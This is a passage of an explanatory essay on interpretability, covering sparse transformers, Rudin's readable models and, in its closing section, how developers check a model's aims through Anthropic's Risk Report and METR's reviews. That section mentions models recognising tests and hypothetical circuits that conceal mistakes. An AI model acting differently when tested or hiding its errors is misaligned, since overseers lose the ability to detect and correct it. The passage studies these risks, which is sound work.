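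*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether people can explain the effect of a single non-zero parameter. A substantial fraction of these parameters passed in sparse models, including one from Gao and colleagues, and far fewer passed in ordinary models. Parameters that are zero need no explanation, so most of a sparse model may be readable piece by piece. Even if every piece has a meaning, a property called decomposability, a person would still have to put a great many pieces together to predict what the model will do.

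### Would a readable model have done as well?

Explaining learned formulas would be unnecessary if readable ones could predict equally well. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that they can for many important decisions, and that people should replace black boxes with readable models instead of trying to explain them. She reasoned that an explanation that always agreed with the black box could replace it. An explanation that agrees 90 per cent of the time is wrong about the model in one case out of ten, and the user does not know which cases those are.

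Her best-known example is predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula that can draw on more than 100 pieces of information. Rudin and colleagues found a one-sentence rule that is about as accurate. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

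Lipton retells a case from Rich Caruana and colleagues that shows what a readable formula can reveal. A model trained to predict deaths from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. The prediction was accurate because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care might have sent them home. Test data from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, since asthma patients in those data did survive more often. A doctor who saw the rule would have recognised the problem.

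There is also a general reason to expect simple formulas to exist. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many very different models often have nearly the same error. Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr later argued that a large set of such models is likely to include a simple one, and that noisy data tend to make the set larger.

Noise can hide the error added by shortening a formula. Suppose a polynomial has 286 uncorrelated terms, each with an average square of 1 before it is multiplied by its coefficient. Three terms have large coefficients, and the other 283 have coefficients of 0.01. Dropping those 283 terms adds 283·0.01², or about 0.028, to the mean squared error. If noise already contributes an error of 1, the total rises by less than 3 per cent, and a test may not detect the difference. Without noise, the error rises from zero to 0.028, so the short formula is plainly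 worse.

A program may not be able to find a simple formula quickly even when one exists, because the search is NP-hard in general. But for small enough problems, programs can find the best short decision tree and prove that nothing in their candidate space is better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment formulas add only weak evidence that simple formulas can be accurate. Their two-feature version was almost as accurate as the eight-feature one, but the researchers had forced both to share the same main coefficients.

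Rudin's claim was about data with meaningful inputs, such as age or number of arrests, and the evidence for it is strongest there. When measurements are nearly free of noise and follow a short law, symbolic regression can recover that law. In a photograph, however, a single pixel means almost nothing by itself. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, a neural network's top five guesses missed the right label for 15 per cent of photographs. The best system built on features designed by people, which was not a short formula either, missed it for 26 per cent.

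In 2019 Chaofan Chen, Rudin and others also built a network for photographs. It identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training photographs, and it was nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. A user can see that it matched the bird's wing to a wing in a particular training photograph. But an ordinary network with millions of parameters computes how similar the two wings are, so people can read only the last step. The four-term equation for stiff materials is similar, because its two inputs came from a neural network.

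The first obstacle to reading a learned formula for language is its length. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and textbooks contain 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fill about 2,800 of the volumes described above if printed as digits with no waste. Nobody can simulate a formula that contains all of that, however well designed it is. Dropping the small terms doesn't help, because many of them are rare facts and rare turns of phrase that matter to the people who ask about them.

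A language model could still be divisible into parts that people can understand separately, as an encyclopedia is. The weight-sparse transformers are the most direct attempt so far to build such a model. With current methods, readable models seem to need much more compute, but better methods might reduce this, since Gao and colleagues list several inefficiencies in their own training. They also raise the possibility that capable models do some things in ways that have no simple description.

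### Checking a model's aims

Developers want to read a model mainly to learn what it would do when nobody is testing it. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Test scores alone cannot rule out misalignment, but people who could read the whole formula could check for it directly.

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, has to rely on other evidence to argue that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that the company has failed to notice. It gives four reasons: experience with earlier models, experiments in which Anthropic deliberately designed harmful training, the way it trained the current models, and its assessment of their behaviour and alignment. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

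Looking inside the model can contribute to such an assessment. The *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, covers a report on Claude Opus 4.6 that used interpretability work as part of its evidence. But partial reading works better for finding a bad aim than for ruling one out. Researchers learn something definite if they find a circuit that makes a model conceal its mistakes, but if they find none, one may still lie in the part of the calculation that their methods do not explain, which is most of it in a large model.

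METR also reviewed the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

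The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR says it did not change its conclusions. An argument from limited capability also weakens as models improve, so more of the case will have to rest on evidence about aims.

Gao and colleagues suggest a smaller goal than reading a whole model. Developers could train a sparse model to match a large one only on tasks that involve deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals, and then read the sparse model. This would take far less computation. But someone would have to choose the tasks, and developers could miss an aim that affects behaviour only in other situations.
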